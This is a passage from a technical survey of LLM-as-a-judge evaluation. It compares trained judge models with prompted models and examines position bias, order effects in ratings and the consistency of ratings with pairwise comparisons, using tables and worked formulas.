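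FARE's large lead on When2Call is weaker evidence of its ability than it appears, because its training data included preference pairs from the benchmark's creators. Most of the other models probably weren't trained on this kind of question. Xu and colleagues filtered their training data for overlapping text, which makes memorised answers less likely but doesn't remove the advantage of training on similar questions.

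Finding wrong steps is a harder test for a multi-task judge because the specialised models are strong. Most are process reward models, which score each step of a solution without writing a critique. On ProcessBench, where the judge must find the first error in a mathematical solution, FARE-20B scored 84.4. Qwen2.5-Math-72B-PRM, a specialised model more than three times its size, scored 78.3. The gap was wider on the two harder parts of the benchmark, which use olympiad problems.

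The smaller FARE model, FARE-8B, scored 63.5, below two specialists of similar size, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM (73.5) and ActPRM-7B (76.0). Xu and colleagues call FARE-8B the best small judge on this benchmark, but they count only judges that write out their evaluation. The next best of those, StepWiser-7B, scored 61.9. FARE-8B trailed ActPRM-7B by 12.5 points even though FARE's training mixture included ActPRM's training data. The other formats in the mixture may have diluted that data, but the two judges also started from different base models, so the cause of the gap is unclear.

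FARE-20B was also relatively weak at giving ratings. On two chat benchmarks, its scores correlated with human ratings at 0.649 and 0.616, compared with 0.720 and 0.677 for LMUnit-70B, which scores answers against short tests written in ordinary language. The comparison is uneven because LMUnit-70B is larger, but FARE-20B had overcome a similar disadvantage on ProcessBench. FARE-20B's developers had concentrated on reasoning and given it few ratings to learn from.

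### How much comes from the base model

Comparing judges from different developers mixes the effect of training with the effect of the starting model. Comparing each judge with a related model that wasn't trained as a judge separates the two better. For FARE-20B, this is gpt-oss-20B, the open-weight OpenAI model it started from. For FARE-8B, the nearest equivalent is Qwen3-8B, the ordinary chat model of the same family. The first, second and fifth rows show consistent accuracy.

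| Benchmark | Qwen3-8B | FARE-8B | gpt-oss-20B | FARE-20B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench | 52.3 | 55.7 | 59.4 | 64.3 |
| ReasoningJudgeBench | 43.6 | 51.1 | 50.5 | 57.1 |
| PPE Correctness | 64.8 | 63.8 | 71.7 | 74.4 |
| RM-Bench | 79.9 | 79.2 | 89.9 | 90.5 |
| When2Call | 64.8 | 80.3 | 61.3 | 76.7 |
| ProcessBench | 56.7 | 63.5 | 73.9 | 84.4 |
| VerifyBench | 94.0 | 93.2 | 92.0 | 95.0 |
| VerifyBench-Hard | 70.9 | 78.4 | 83.6 | 85.1 |

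FARE-20B improves on gpt-oss-20B in every row, but the gain is 15.3 points on When2Call, 10.5 on ProcessBench and only 0.6 on RM-Bench. Without any judge training, gpt-oss-20B scored 89.9 on RM-Bench, compared with 82.7 for J1-70B, so it already had most of FARE-20B's lead over larger judges on that benchmark.

FARE-8B scores slightly below Qwen3-8B on three of the eight tests (PPE Correctness, RM-Bench and VerifyBench). Xu and colleagues found Qwen3-8B hard to train further, so they started from the raw base model and gave it a first round of grading examples from a larger model. FARE-8B beats that weaker starting point on all eight tests, so the training did help. But someone choosing a model to download could also pick Qwen3-8B, which is slightly better on those three.

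A larger model can also make up for a lack of judge training. The 120-billion-parameter version of gpt-oss beat FARE-20B on six of the eight tests, including JudgeBench (70.3 to 64.3). FARE-20B led by 6.7 points on When2Call and 0.9 on ProcessBench. GPT-5 was far ahead on JudgeBench at 84.9, but almost level with FARE-20B on ProcessBench at 84.6. All the gpt-oss models ran with low reasoning effort, which suits a judge that has to be fast but probably understates what the models can do.

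Training sometimes helped more in practical use than on benchmarks. In one experiment, a small Llama model wrote ten answers to each problem in MATH, a set of competition problems, and a judge picked the best. Llama's accuracy with a single answer was 24.7%, and a perfect judge would have raised it to 53.5%. With prompts that asked for a critique, gpt-oss-20B raised it to 29.8% and FARE-20B to 49.9%. However, FARE's training data included questions from the MATH dataset. On BigCodeBench, a programming test, the two judges were only about two points apart (39.3% and 41.2%).

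FARE-8B was less dependable in this role. When it chose among answers from Qwen2.5-32B, a stronger model, accuracy on one mathematics benchmark fell from 75.2% to 70.0%. A weak judge can do harm by selecting a worse answer over a good model's usual one, and users would have done better here to keep the first answer.

Xu and colleagues also used FARE as the verifier in reinforcement learning. A 7-billion-parameter model answered questions in mathematics, science and other subjects, and the verifier checked each answer against a reference to decide the reward. With FARE-20B as verifier, the trained model averaged 45.2 on six benchmarks. That was about 5.6 points (14.1%) higher than with a string-matching program, and about 3.9 points (9.4%) higher than with General-Verifier, a specialised judge trained on verification examples from the same source as the questions. The gain over General-Verifier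 is good evidence for the multi-task judge, because the specialist was grading the kind of data it was built for.

### New criteria

The results so far are mostly for criteria that the judges' developers anticipated. In *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, Biskupski and Kleber (2026) tested judging on criteria supplied by users. They assembled 534 items in eight categories, such as illegal activity, personal information and harm to a company's brand, and the judge had to give each item one of two labels.

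The researchers compared five specialised models with Qwen2.5 7B, an ordinary chat model given a simple prompt. On average, all five did worse than the chat model. The two versions of ShieldGemma, Google's safety filter, did about as well as random guessing. Prometheus 2 beat the chat model only on personal information, although its developers had designed it to accept custom criteria.

This is weaker evidence against trained judges than it first appears. Four of the five models are safety filters, which look for a fixed list of harms and were not designed to follow a new rubric. When used as intended, one of them, Granite 3 Guardian, beat the chat model in four of six categories. The fifth model, Prometheus 2, was not trained to choose between two labels. The test set was also small, with only 34 items in one category, and one person supplied all the labels.

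The study does show that a narrowly trained judge serves a user poorly when their needs change. It didn't include judges trained on many formats, such as FARE or SFR-Judge, so it doesn't show that they have the same problem. Wang and colleagues report that SFR-Judge's results varied little with prompts it had not seen in training, as expected from their approach.

### Further training for one domain

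A prompt can state a new criterion without conveying exactly how good an answer must be to pass. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* argues that the pass mark an off-the-shelf model learned in training rarely matches the one a particular product needs. If so, a team might do best to start with a general judge and specialise it with a small amount of its own data.

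Xu and colleagues specialised a general judge, FARE-20B, for code by giving it one more round of training on 15,000 comparisons of programming answers. They called the result FARE-Code. In the hardest part of their test, the judge had to choose the better of two test cases for a program. FARE-20B beat gpt-oss-20B by 11.7 points on this task, and the extra training added 10.5 more. Together, these gains equal 65% of gpt-oss-20B's score. But the researchers did not train gpt-oss-20B directly on the same 15,000 comparisons, so it isn't clear how much the earlier general training contributed.

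Wang and colleagues ran that control by training both SFR-Judge-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the chat model SFR-Judge had started from, on 12,500 comparisons of answers based on supplied documents. On a benchmark of 2,000 similar comparisons, the specialised SFR-Judge scored 55.6% and the best specialised Llama 45.2%. OpenAI's o1, a much larger reasoning model, scored 55.3%. The two small models had the same architecture and the same specialist data, so the ten-point gap is a fairly direct measure of the benefit of general judge training.

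The researchers also measured how much general accuracy the judge lost as it specialised. They tried five values of the DPO setting β, from 0.7 (the least specialised) down to 0.01. As they lowered β, accuracy on the specialist benchmark rose and average accuracy on the original seven comparison benchmarks slowly fell, though the drop was small even at 0.01.

A few hundred examples can also help. In *JudgePanel*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model to write out a discussion among several imaginary graders before giving its verdict. They then adapted it with 200 to 500 labelled examples per benchmark using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

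| Benchmark | Before adaptation | After adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench | 74.5% | 77.9% |
| RewardBench | 91.3% | 93.3% |
| RM-Bench | 87.5% | 90.0% |
| PPE | 45.6% | 46.7% |

The gains are modest, between 1.1 and 3.5 points. As few as 200 examples produced an improvement, and returns diminished beyond 500. The adaptation examples came from datasets related to each benchmark, so the results show what a team can gain when it knows what its judge will grade, but provide little evidence about performance on anything else.

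A judge can be adapted without changing its weights. *Adapting LLM Judges to Observed Human Annotation Policy through Soft Prompt Tuning* (2026) describes learning a short sequence of vectors from human labels and placing it in front of the prompt, and applies this method to open judges for bias, toxicity and personalisation. In principle, a team could keep a single judge and store a small prefix for each domain, which would preserve much of the practical appeal of one model.

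### Trained judges and prompted models in late 2026

The other alternative to a specialised judge is a strong general-purpose model with a good prompt. In August 2026, Qian and colleagues compared four such models with eight trained judges. DeepSeek-R1-70B, an open-weight reasoning model, beat all eight on three of the four benchmarks and trailed the best of them by less than a point on the fourth, RewardBench. But their own judge, JudgePanel, beat DeepSeek-R1-70B on all four with a fifth of its parameters. Good judge training can therefore still help a great deal, though the comparison included none of the leading models of late 2026.

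Subramanian's November results did include them. The JudgeBench scores of Opus 5.5 (94.7%) and GPT-5.6 with reasoning (93.1%) average the accuracy from both answer orders, so they can't be set directly beside FARE's consistent accuracy. It is possible, however, to work out the highest average that FARE could have reached. Let c be the share of pairs that a judge gets right in both orders and s the share it gets right in only one. Its average accuracy a is then:

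a = c + s/2 ≤ c + (1 − c)/2 = (1 + c)/2

For FARE-20B, c is 0.643, so its average accuracy is at most 82.1%. That is 11 points below GPT-5.6 with reasoning, apparently on the same 350 pairs. FARE-20B is a small model from 2025, and a judge trained from a newer base would presumably do better. But on hard questions of correctness, the best prompted models clearly outperform the trained judges with published results on this benchmark.

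Reasoning seems to explain this more than size does. Subramanian compared the decision model Kev-4B with Qwen3.5-4B, an ordinary model of the same size. When neither reasoned and Kev checked each answer against a checklist of questions, they were statistically indistinguishable on four of five benchmarks. When Qwen3.5-4B could reason for up to 4,000 tokens, its JudgeBench accuracy rose from 65.6% to 84.0%, compared with 68.3% for Kev with its checklist. But the reasoning model took a median of 117 seconds per verdict on a laptop, while Kev took 0.7.

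Without reasoning, the large prompted models lose much of their advantage. GPT-5.6 then scores 84.4% on JudgeBench, almost the same as the best decision model, d1-ultra, at 84.6%. Across five benchmarks, five of the fourteen decision models were statistically indistinguishable from GPT-5.6 without reasoning. On RewardBench 2, where the judge picks the best of four answers, the strongest decision model scored 87.0%, slightly below Opus 5.5 with reasoning at 88.5%. A trained judge can therefore be a sensible choice for ordinary preferences or very large volumes of grading. The exception is long inputs, where even the strongest decision models trailed GPT-5.6 by 10 to 12 points.

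*JEV-as-a-Judge* found six open-weight decision models whose accuracy was within sampling error of Jev's 88.3% on a pool of 4,850 public judgments. The best reached 89.0%.

For easier grading, prompting is often enough even with a small model. *SLMJury* (2026) tested how well 16 small models could judge whether other models' answers were correct. Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model with no judge training, agreed with the known verdicts 89.6% of the time across eight benchmarks. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026), ten reasoning models averaged 96.5% accuracy on 600 question-and-answer pairs. In the same study, prompted judges also rated toxicity better than standard toxicity classifiers.

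Prompted models also grade some kinds of task better than others. In *SLMJury*, the gap between accuracy on mathematics and on general tasks ranged from under 10% to nearly 40%, depending on the model family. Of the 13 judges that could either answer quickly or reason first, 8 did better on mathematics when they answered quickly, and 8 did better on general tasks when they reasoned.

Mikhailov and colleagues found similar variation between criteria. GPT-4o-mini nearly matched Gemini 2.5 Pro on overall quality, with a macro-F1 of 48.1% against 49.1%, but on safety it scored only 18.6% against Gemini's 46.1%. A team that chose the cheaper model for its overall-quality score could not have told from that score how poorly it graded safety.

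## How much does the order of the answers change the verdict?

Judge models often change their verdict when the same two answers are shown in the opposite order. In a recent test on closely matched summaries, judges changed their verdicts on between a quarter and a half of all pairs. When a judge rates a single answer, its score can also depend on the order in which the rubric lists the options. Some studies report almost no position bias, mainly because they measure something different.

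### Measuring position bias

Position bias is the tendency to favour an answer or option because of where it appears. Researchers test for it by showing the judge each pair in both orders. The *flip rate* is the share of pairs on which the verdict changes, and *consistent accuracy* is the share that the judge gets right both times. Another measure, |P(first wins) − 0.5|, is how far the first-placed answer's share of wins across all verdicts is from one half.

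Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs of answers in both orders, giving 200 verdicts. It is right in both orders on 60 pairs, wrong in both on 10, and changes its verdict on 30. Each changed verdict means one right and one wrong, so average accuracy is (120 + 30) / 200 = 75%. Consistent accuracy, which counts only the pairs it judges correctly in both orders, is 60%.

Suppose the judge picks whichever answer comes first in 24 of the 30 flipped pairs, and whichever comes second in the other 6. Each of the 70 stable pairs adds one win for first place, because the same answer wins in both orders. The 24 flips add 48 more and the 6 add none, so first place wins 118 of the 200 verdicts, or 59%, and the aggregate bias is 0.09. If the flips split 15 to 15, first place wins 100 verdicts and the aggregate bias is zero, but the flip rate is still 30%.

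In general, let f₁ be the share of pairs on which the judge picks first place both times, and f₂ the share on which it picks second place both times. When every verdict names a winner:

flip rate = f₁ + f₂

|P(first wins) − 0.5| = |f₁ − f₂| / 2

The aggregate measure can never exceed half the flip rate, and it is zero whenever the flips in the two directions balance.

Unlike average accuracy, consistent accuracy distinguishes position bias from random guessing. A judge that always picks the first answer has a consistent accuracy of zero, while random guessing is expected to give 25%, but both give an average accuracy of 50%. Guessing alone can't easily explain why RM-R1-14B fell below 25% on When2Call, so the judge must have favoured one position or preferred the wrong kind of answer.

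*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) provides a real example of a misleading aggregate. The first answer won most of GPT-4.1-mini's verdicts on 17 of 29 questions, which is not significantly different from an even split. But 24 of the 29 questions showed significant position bias when the researchers tested them individually. (Repeating a question in the same order doesn't reveal the problem, since a judge can have high test-retest reliability and strong position bias.)

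### Closely matched summaries

In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four open-weight models summarise 200 science articles from the Guardian. Without a length limit, judges picked the longer summary in 74% of decided comparisons. The researchers therefore limited each summary to about a tenth of the article's length, and the figure fell to 57%.

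Four judges then compared the summaries in pairs, with six pairs for each of 200 articles, or 1,200 in total. Each judge saw every pair in both orders and had to name a winner. The researchers ran the whole test twice, once with the article above the summaries and once with it below. The last column of the table was calculated from their published rates using the formula above.

| Judge | Article | First place both times | Second place both times | Flip rate | Aggregate bias |
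|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Above | 52.2% | 1.0% | 53.2% | 0.256 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Below | 7.2% | 25.5% | 32.7% | 0.092 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Above | 10.7% | 17.3% | 28.0% | 0.033 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Below | 10.2% | 35.7% | 45.9% | 0.128 |
| GPT-5-mini | Above | 15.4% | 11.7% | 27.1% | 0.019 |
| GPT-5-mini | Below | 8.4% | 40.2% | 48.6% | 0.159 |
| gpt-oss-120B | Above | 19.3% | 5.9% | 25.2% | 0.067 |
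| gpt-oss-120B | Below | 11.3% | 12.3% | 23.7% | 0.005 |

Flip rates range from 24% to 53%. The model in the last row, gpt-oss-120B, is close to the worked example with evenly split flips. It has almost no aggregate bias, yet it changed its verdict on nearly a quarter of the pairs.

In seven of the eight rows, the judge favoured the summary next to the article, which is the first summary when the article is above and the second when it is below. DeepSeek-V3.1 went from strongly favouring the first summary to clearly favouring the second when only the layout changed. A bias measured with one prompt may therefore not apply to another.

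Zarei and colleagues suggest that judges choose by position when they can't distinguish the summaries by quality. Their data fit this explanation but don't prove it, because the pairs whose verdicts flipped were only very slightly more alike than the pairs whose verdicts didn't.

### How strongly different judges lean

A judge that picks answer A when A comes first may prefer A, or it may prefer first place. Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *BayesJudge*, separate the two with a statistical model. Let θ be the strength of the judge's preference for A on its merits, and β the strength of its preference for first place. The log-odds that it picks A over B are:

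- with A first: ℓ_AB = 2θ + 2β
- with B first: ℓ_BA = 2θ − 2β

Adding the equations removes β, and subtracting them removes θ:

θ = (ℓ_AB + ℓ_BA) / 4

β = (ℓ_AB − ℓ_BA) / 4

If a judge sees each pair of answers in only one order, its verdicts depend on the sum θ + β, so the effect of position, β, can't be separated from θ. In practice judges return verdicts instead of log-odds, so the method has to estimate β from many pairs judged in both orders.

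The researchers applied the model to three judges comparing pairs of news summaries, with ties allowed. All three favored the summary shown second, but to very different degrees. The third column below follows from the model, in which a judge that doesn't call a tie between two equally good answers picks the first with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−2β)).

| Judge | β | Chance of picking the first of two equal answers | Pairs with second place chosen twice | Pairs with first place chosen twice |
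|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −0.11 | 45% | 68 | 38 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.57 | 24% | 273 | 27 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −2.35 | 1% | 794 | 1 |

DeepSeek-V4-Flash's position bias is small enough that it could be zero. Claude Haiku 4.5's is so strong that when two answers are close in quality, a verdict based on only one order would be almost useless.

The model gives each judge one fixed β, but the results with different layouts suggest that the true value also depends on the prompt. GPT-4o-mini, for example, leaned towards the second answer here and in both of Zarei and colleagues' layouts, but in *The Coin Flip Judge?* the first answer won on 21 of 29 questions. A team therefore can't correct its own results by subtracting a position bias taken from a published table.

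### Order effects in single ratings

A judge that rates one answer at a time sees only one answer, so there is no answer order to change. But its prompt usually lists the possible scores with a description of each, so the judge is in effect answering a multiple-choice question. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the order of that list matters.

Six open-weight judges scored the same items with the five score descriptions in ten different orders. Five orders were rotations of 1-2-3-4-5 and five were rotations of 5-4-3-2-1, so each score appeared twice in each position. A judge whose choices depended only on the descriptions would choose each position 20% of the time, whatever scores the answers deserved.

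On a set of 1,600 summary ratings, Gemma-3-27B chose the last position 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B favored the first position, choosing it 27.8% of the time and the last 16.8%. GPT-OSS-120B was close to even at 20.3% and 21.1%. The bias persisted with other scales, and for most of the judges it was strongest with two or nine options. The two-option result matters for multi-task judges because verification and simple classification also offer two options.

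These preferences can change which answer wins. The researchers ranked four answers to each prompt, once with scores from the usual order and once with the average over all ten orders. The top answer differed on 15% to 41% of prompts, depending on the judge and the dataset. Even GPT-OSS-120B, the least biased judge, changed its top answer on 21% to 38% of prompts. Some of these changes may come from breaking ties, because whole-number scores from a single order can easily tie, while averages over ten orders rarely do.

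The order of criteria also affects scores. When a prompt asked for scores on several criteria at once, moving a criterion up or down the list significantly changed its scores in 58 of 60 combinations of judge and criterion. The largest shift in a mean score was 0.80 points on a five-point scale, for Qwen3.5-9B. A team that shuffles the score options but always lists "coherence" before "fluency" would still have this problem.

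### Why one study found almost no position bias

By contrast, *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) found position bias of at most 0.04 in all five judges it tested, which included Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o. Style bias, a preference for answers with markdown formatting over plain prose with the same content, ranged from 0.10 for GPT-4o to 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Soumik calls position bias negligible and suggests that better instruction tuning has reduced it.

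The design of the test explains much of the difference. Soumik measured position bias on 50 pairs of *identical* answers and allowed ties, so a judge could score zero for bias just by detecting that the texts matched and calling a tie. Zarei and colleagues made their judges choose between summaries that differed in content. Passing Soumik's easier test doesn't show what a judge will do with two different answers of similar quality.

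Soumik also uses a different measure, P(first) − P(second), in which wins for the answer in first place cancel wins for the answer in second place. When every verdict names a winner, this equals f₁ − f₂, twice the quantity inside the aggregate measure above. On this scale, Zarei and colleagues' results are −0.01 for gpt-oss-120B with the article below and about 0.04 for GPT-5-mini with the article above. Both would count as negligible, although these judges flipped on 24% and 27% of the pairs.

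Soumik's own results also show verdicts changing with order. In one experiment, each judge compared the answers in both orders, and the program recorded a tie whenever the two verdicts disagreed. Claude Sonnet 4 had ties on 32.8% of pairs, including some it called a tie both times, so the true disagreement rate is lower. A more careful prompt cut the ties to 12.5% under the same rule. Soumik calls this change of verdict with order *position sensitivity*, to distinguish it from a consistent preference for the first or second answer.

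The style result still matters because two human annotators preferred the markdown version only 57% of the time on a sample of 30 pairs, while four of the five judges preferred it 73% to 97% of the time. Swapping the answers can't correct this bias, because the formatting moves with the answer. But the gap between 0.76 and 0.04 exaggerates how much more style matters than position, since only the style test gave judges a visible difference to react to.

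### How a fixed order can hide the problem

A benchmark that always puts the better answer in the same place can reward position bias, and its score doesn't show whether the judge's verdicts flip when the order changes. In the worked example with 24 flips towards first place, the judge scores 84% if the better answer always comes first (60 + 24) and 66% if it always comes second (60 + 6).

*Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measures this effect with a benchmark called JudgeBiasBench. Its position test has 500 pairs of answers, with the better answer first in the original version and second in the swapped version. The paper reports each judge's accuracy on the original version and the share of those correct verdicts that become wrong after the swap. Together, these figures give the share of pairs that each judge got right in both orders, shown in the last column.

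| Judge | Right with the better answer first | Share of these that turn wrong | Right in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 86.4% | 45.8% | 46.8% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 83.0% | 52.8% | 39.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 79.6% | 9.6% | 72.0% |
| Selene Mini (8B) | 71.6% | 15.1% | 60.8% |
| Prometheus 2 (7B) | 66.2% | 30.8% | 45.8% |

When the better answer comes first, Qwen3-8B is the most accurate of the eleven text-writing judges in the study, almost seven points ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But Claude leads by 25 points when a verdict has to be right in both orders. The two multi-task judges, Selene Mini and Prometheus 2, also differ considerably, so training for several formats doesn't by itself determine how much the order of the answers affects a judge's accuracy.

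JudgeBiasBench's position measure counts only verdicts that are right when the better answer comes first and wrong when it comes second. It leaves out the opposite change, from wrong to right, which happens when a judge favours the second answer.

Whether a score on a general judge benchmark shows order effects depends more on the scoring rule than on the benchmark. On RewardBench, JudgeBench, RMB and RM-Bench, Zhou and colleagues required two correct verdicts, one for each order of the answers. FARE's scores on RM-Bench and PPE Correctness are ordinary accuracy, so they don't show whether verdicts flip when the answers are swapped. Selene Mini scores 71.9% on RM-Bench in FARE's results and 58.0% under Zhou and colleagues' stricter rule, though different prompts may explain some of the gap.

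The judge in the worked example would score 84% if we reported only the higher-scoring of its two runs, as SFR-Judge's developers did. Placing the better answer at random is fairer than always putting it first, because the expected score is then the average of the two runs, 75%. But random placement doesn't show how many verdicts would change if the answers were swapped.

### Judging both orders and allowing ties

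The usual remedy is to run every comparison in both orders, which doubles the number of judge calls. A team can then average the two results, giving each answer half a win when the verdicts disagree, or record disagreements as ties. When ranking systems, averaging cancels any overall advantage from being shown first, but it doesn't help a team that needs to know which of two particular answers is better.

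Recording a tie had mixed results in Soumik's experiments. On 400 comparisons from MT-Bench, where human labels include ties, Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement with people rose from 63.5% to 68.2%. The other four judges gained three points or less. All five judges lost between 1.5 and 11.1 points of accuracy on LLMBar, a set of pairs in which one answer is clearly better but the other looks appealing.

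Part of that loss comes from the scoring, because a benchmark with no true ties counts every recorded tie as an error. Scored this way, the judge in the worked example drops from 75% to 60%. A recorded tie still shows that the verdict was unreliable. It is less useful in a pipeline that must choose one answer, but a team could send the disputed pairs to a stronger judge or a person.

Better prompting can reduce the number of disputed pairs. When Soumik combined the swap with a rubric and step-by-step reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with people on MT-Bench rose from 58.0% to 69.5%. On LLMBar, reasoning without the swap worked best for Claude, raising its accuracy from 74.0% to 87.0%.

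Another option is to let the judge call a tie. A good theoretical reason to do so is that, as Zhang and colleagues show, you can't tell from forced choices how often answers are equally good. A judge that picks A in 60% of forced choices might find no ties, or it might find ties in 50% of cases, prefer A in 30%, and prefer B in 20%.

Zarei and colleagues got mixed results when they added an "Equal" verdict to their test. Direct reversals, in which the judge picked opposite winners in the two orders, became less common in seven of the eight settings. But many judges now gave "Equal" in one order and a winner in the other. With these cases included, total disagreement between the two orders rose in six of the eight settings. For GPT-5-mini with the article above, it rose from 27.1% to 39.2%, although direct reversals fell to 12.8%.

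Adding the "Equal" option changed which summaries DeepSeek-V3.1 chose. With the article above, it answered "Equal" on only one of 1,200 pairs, but its disagreement rate rose from 53.2% to 69.8%.

The researchers got better results by also having the judge write an analysis before comparing the summaries on each of four criteria, such as informativeness and fluency. Together, the analysis and the "Equal" option cut disagreement by 44% to 65% compared with grading on the same criteria without either. But that baseline often produced more disagreement than asking for an overall preference. The full procedure produced less disagreement than the original forced choice in seven of the eight settings. The exception was GPT-4o-mini with the article above, where disagreement rose from 28.0% to 36.0%.

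Much of the improvement came from ties. The judges rated the summaries "Equal" in both orders on 51% to 67% of comparisons, and chose the same winner in both orders on only 9% to 29%. A judge that always rated summaries "Equal" would be perfectly consistent but have no practical use, and the study had no human labels to check whether the tied summaries really were equally good.

For ratings, the equivalent of swapping the answers is to average over several orders of the score options. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues found that three orders gave 70% of the improvement in agreement with humans that ten orders gave, and five gave 87%. Random orders worked about as well as carefully balanced ones. Repeating the same order ten times gave only 8% of the improvement, so the benefit comes from varying the order rather than merely asking again. The benefit was largest for strongly biased judges.

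Telling the judge to ignore the order left 99% of the bias in place. Showing it two worked examples, one at each end of the scale, reduced the bias by about a third.

Two newer methods aim to use swaps more efficiently. *DIAL* (2026) estimates order effects statistically, much as *BayesJudge* does, and then uses a limited number of human comparisons to align several judges with human preferences. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) found that, for four judges, a simple linear classifier could use the judge's internal activations in one order to predict which verdicts would flip, and that it did better than a baseline without access to activations. A team could then run the swapped comparison only for pairs whose verdicts are likely to flip. Because the classifier needs the judge's activations, this method suits open-weight judges better than API-only ones.

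### Training against position bias

Developers can also try to prevent the problem during training. If the better answer comes first in 70% of the training comparisons, a judge can be right 70% of the time by always choosing the first answer. Balancing the labels, for example by including every pair in both orders, removes that advantage. JudgeLM's developers added swapped copies of their training examples for this reason, but 31.5% of its correct verdicts still turned wrong in Zhou and colleagues' position test. Even after training on balanced labels, a judge that hasn't learned to recognise which of two close answers is better may fall back on position.

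Training on a broad mixture of human judgments may also help. Vu and colleagues report that FLAMe, which was trained on such a mixture, was less sensitive to answer order than popular prompted judges on CoBBLEr, a test of judge biases. That comparison is from 2024, and the models differed in much more than their training labels, so the labels may not explain the difference.

Zhou and colleagues trained judges to resist twelve biases, including position bias. They added training examples in which the worse answer had a misleading advantage, such as a confident tone or a favourable place in the prompt, and used reinforcement learning to reward correct verdicts. For a judge based on Qwen2.5-7B, a bias turned an average of 10.8% of correct verdicts wrong, compared with 20.7% after the same training without these examples.

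Accuracy was slightly lower than for the judge that hadn't seen the extra examples, falling from 53.4% to 49.7% on JudgeBench and from 61.8% to 59.3% on RM-Bench. Adding more of these examples didn't reduce the bias further, and most of the general scores got worse.

The published results don't include a separate figure for position bias after training, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement applies to answer order. There is some reason to doubt that much of it does, because scores fell slightly on all four benchmarks, which count a pair as correct only if the judge is right in both orders. A large drop in verdicts that change with the order should have raised those scores, unless the judge had become worse in other ways. A team that uses a judge trained this way would still need to run it in both orders.

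## Does a judge agree with itself when the format changes?

A judge's ratings often conflict with its own comparisons of the same answers. In one study, this happened on 23% to 37% of pairs, depending on the model. In another, it happened on most pairs where the answers were similar in quality. Some of these conflicts reflect real uncertainty about which answer is better, but many others arise because ratings are too coarse to record a difference that the judge detects when it compares the answers.

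### Ratings against comparisons, and comparisons against each other

A judge that rates answer X above answer Y should also prefer X when it compares the two. Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *TrustJudge*, turn this rule into a test. Let S_x and S_y be the two ratings, and let C(x, y) be 1 if the judge prefers X, −1 if it prefers Y and 0 if it calls a tie. The pair is inconsistent when:

(S_x > S_y and C ≤ 0) or (S_x < S_y and C ≥ 0) or (S_x = S_y and C ≠ 0)

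The *conflict ratio* is the share of pairs that meet this condition.

Comparisons can also contradict each other, which takes at least three answers. Wang, Song and colleagues count two patterns:

- **Cycle:** C(x, y) = 1, C(y, z) = 1 and C(z, x) ≠ −1. The judge prefers X to Y and Y to Z, but doesn't prefer X to Z.
- **Broken tie:** C(x, y) = 0, C(y, z) = 0 and C(x, z) ≠ 0. X ties with Y and Y ties with Z, but X and Z don't tie.

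The *non-transitivity ratio* for groups of k answers is the fraction of those groups that contain at least one of these patterns.

Suppose a judge rates X at 4, Y at 4 and Z at 3, and then compares them:

| Pair | Ratings | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| X and Y | 4 and 4 | X wins | Conflict |
| Y and Z | 4 and 3 | Y wins | Agreement |
| Z and X | 3 and 4 | Z wins | Conflict |

The conflict ratio is two in three. The comparisons also form a cycle, and no ratings could match all of them because S_x would have to be greater than S_y, S_y greater than S_z, and S_z greater than S_x. Every cycle or broken tie therefore guarantees at least one conflict with the ratings, but a conflict can occur without either. If X had won the last comparison, there would be no cycle, but the comparison of X and Y would still have a winner despite their equal ratings.

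The conflict ratio weights both conflicts in the table equally, but the one between Z and X is more serious because the judge reversed its preference. For X and Y, it may have judged both answers to be worth about 4, with one slightly better.

### How often the formats conflict

Wang, Song and colleagues tested judges on answers to 580 questions from two chatbot benchmarks, MT-Bench and ArenaHard. The table shows results for ordinary grading and their remedy, TrustJudge.

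| Judge | Conflict ratio | With TrustJudge | Groups of four with a cycle or broken tie | With TrustJudge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 36.7% | 29.2% | 32.4% | 8.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.7% | 23.8% | 20.3% | 3.8% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 23.3% | 14.9% | 7.2% | 1.9% |
| GPT-4o | 28.0% | 22.6% | 11.7% | 2.8% |

In ordinary grading, each judge compared every pair in both orders, and the researchers recorded a tie when the verdicts differed. Some of the conflicts between ratings and comparisons are therefore caused by answer order. For example, if a judge rates two answers 5 and 3 but changes its verdict when their order is reversed, the recorded tie contradicts the ratings.

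The figures for groups also depend on group size. GPT-4o's rate rises from 11.7% for groups of four answers to 24.3% for groups of five, because four answers contain four possible triples and five contain ten.

Conflicts were more common when judges graded one quality at a time. On 120 ArenaHard questions, Llama-3.1-70B's conflict ratio averaged 52.2% across factuality, coherence and helpfulness. In the main test, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B had a conflict ratio of 58.8%, about twice that of Llama-3.1-8B. Wang, Song and colleagues suggest that training on mathematics damaged the reasoning model's ability to judge, but they didn't test this explanation.

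### What a coarse scale leaves out

Before a judge answers, it assigns a probability to each possible score. In an example from *TrustJudge*, a judge rating a travel post about Hawaii puts 62% on a score of 3 and 38% on a score of 4. If it outputs the most likely score, the post gets a 3. A weaker post with 98% on 3 and 2% on 4 would also get a 3, although the judge's probabilities favour the first.

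The average of the distribution separates them, at 3.38 and 3.02. More generally, suppose the judge puts probability 1 − ε on score s_m and ε on another score s_a. The most likely score is s_m for every ε below 0.5, while the average is:

s_m + ε(s_a − s_m)

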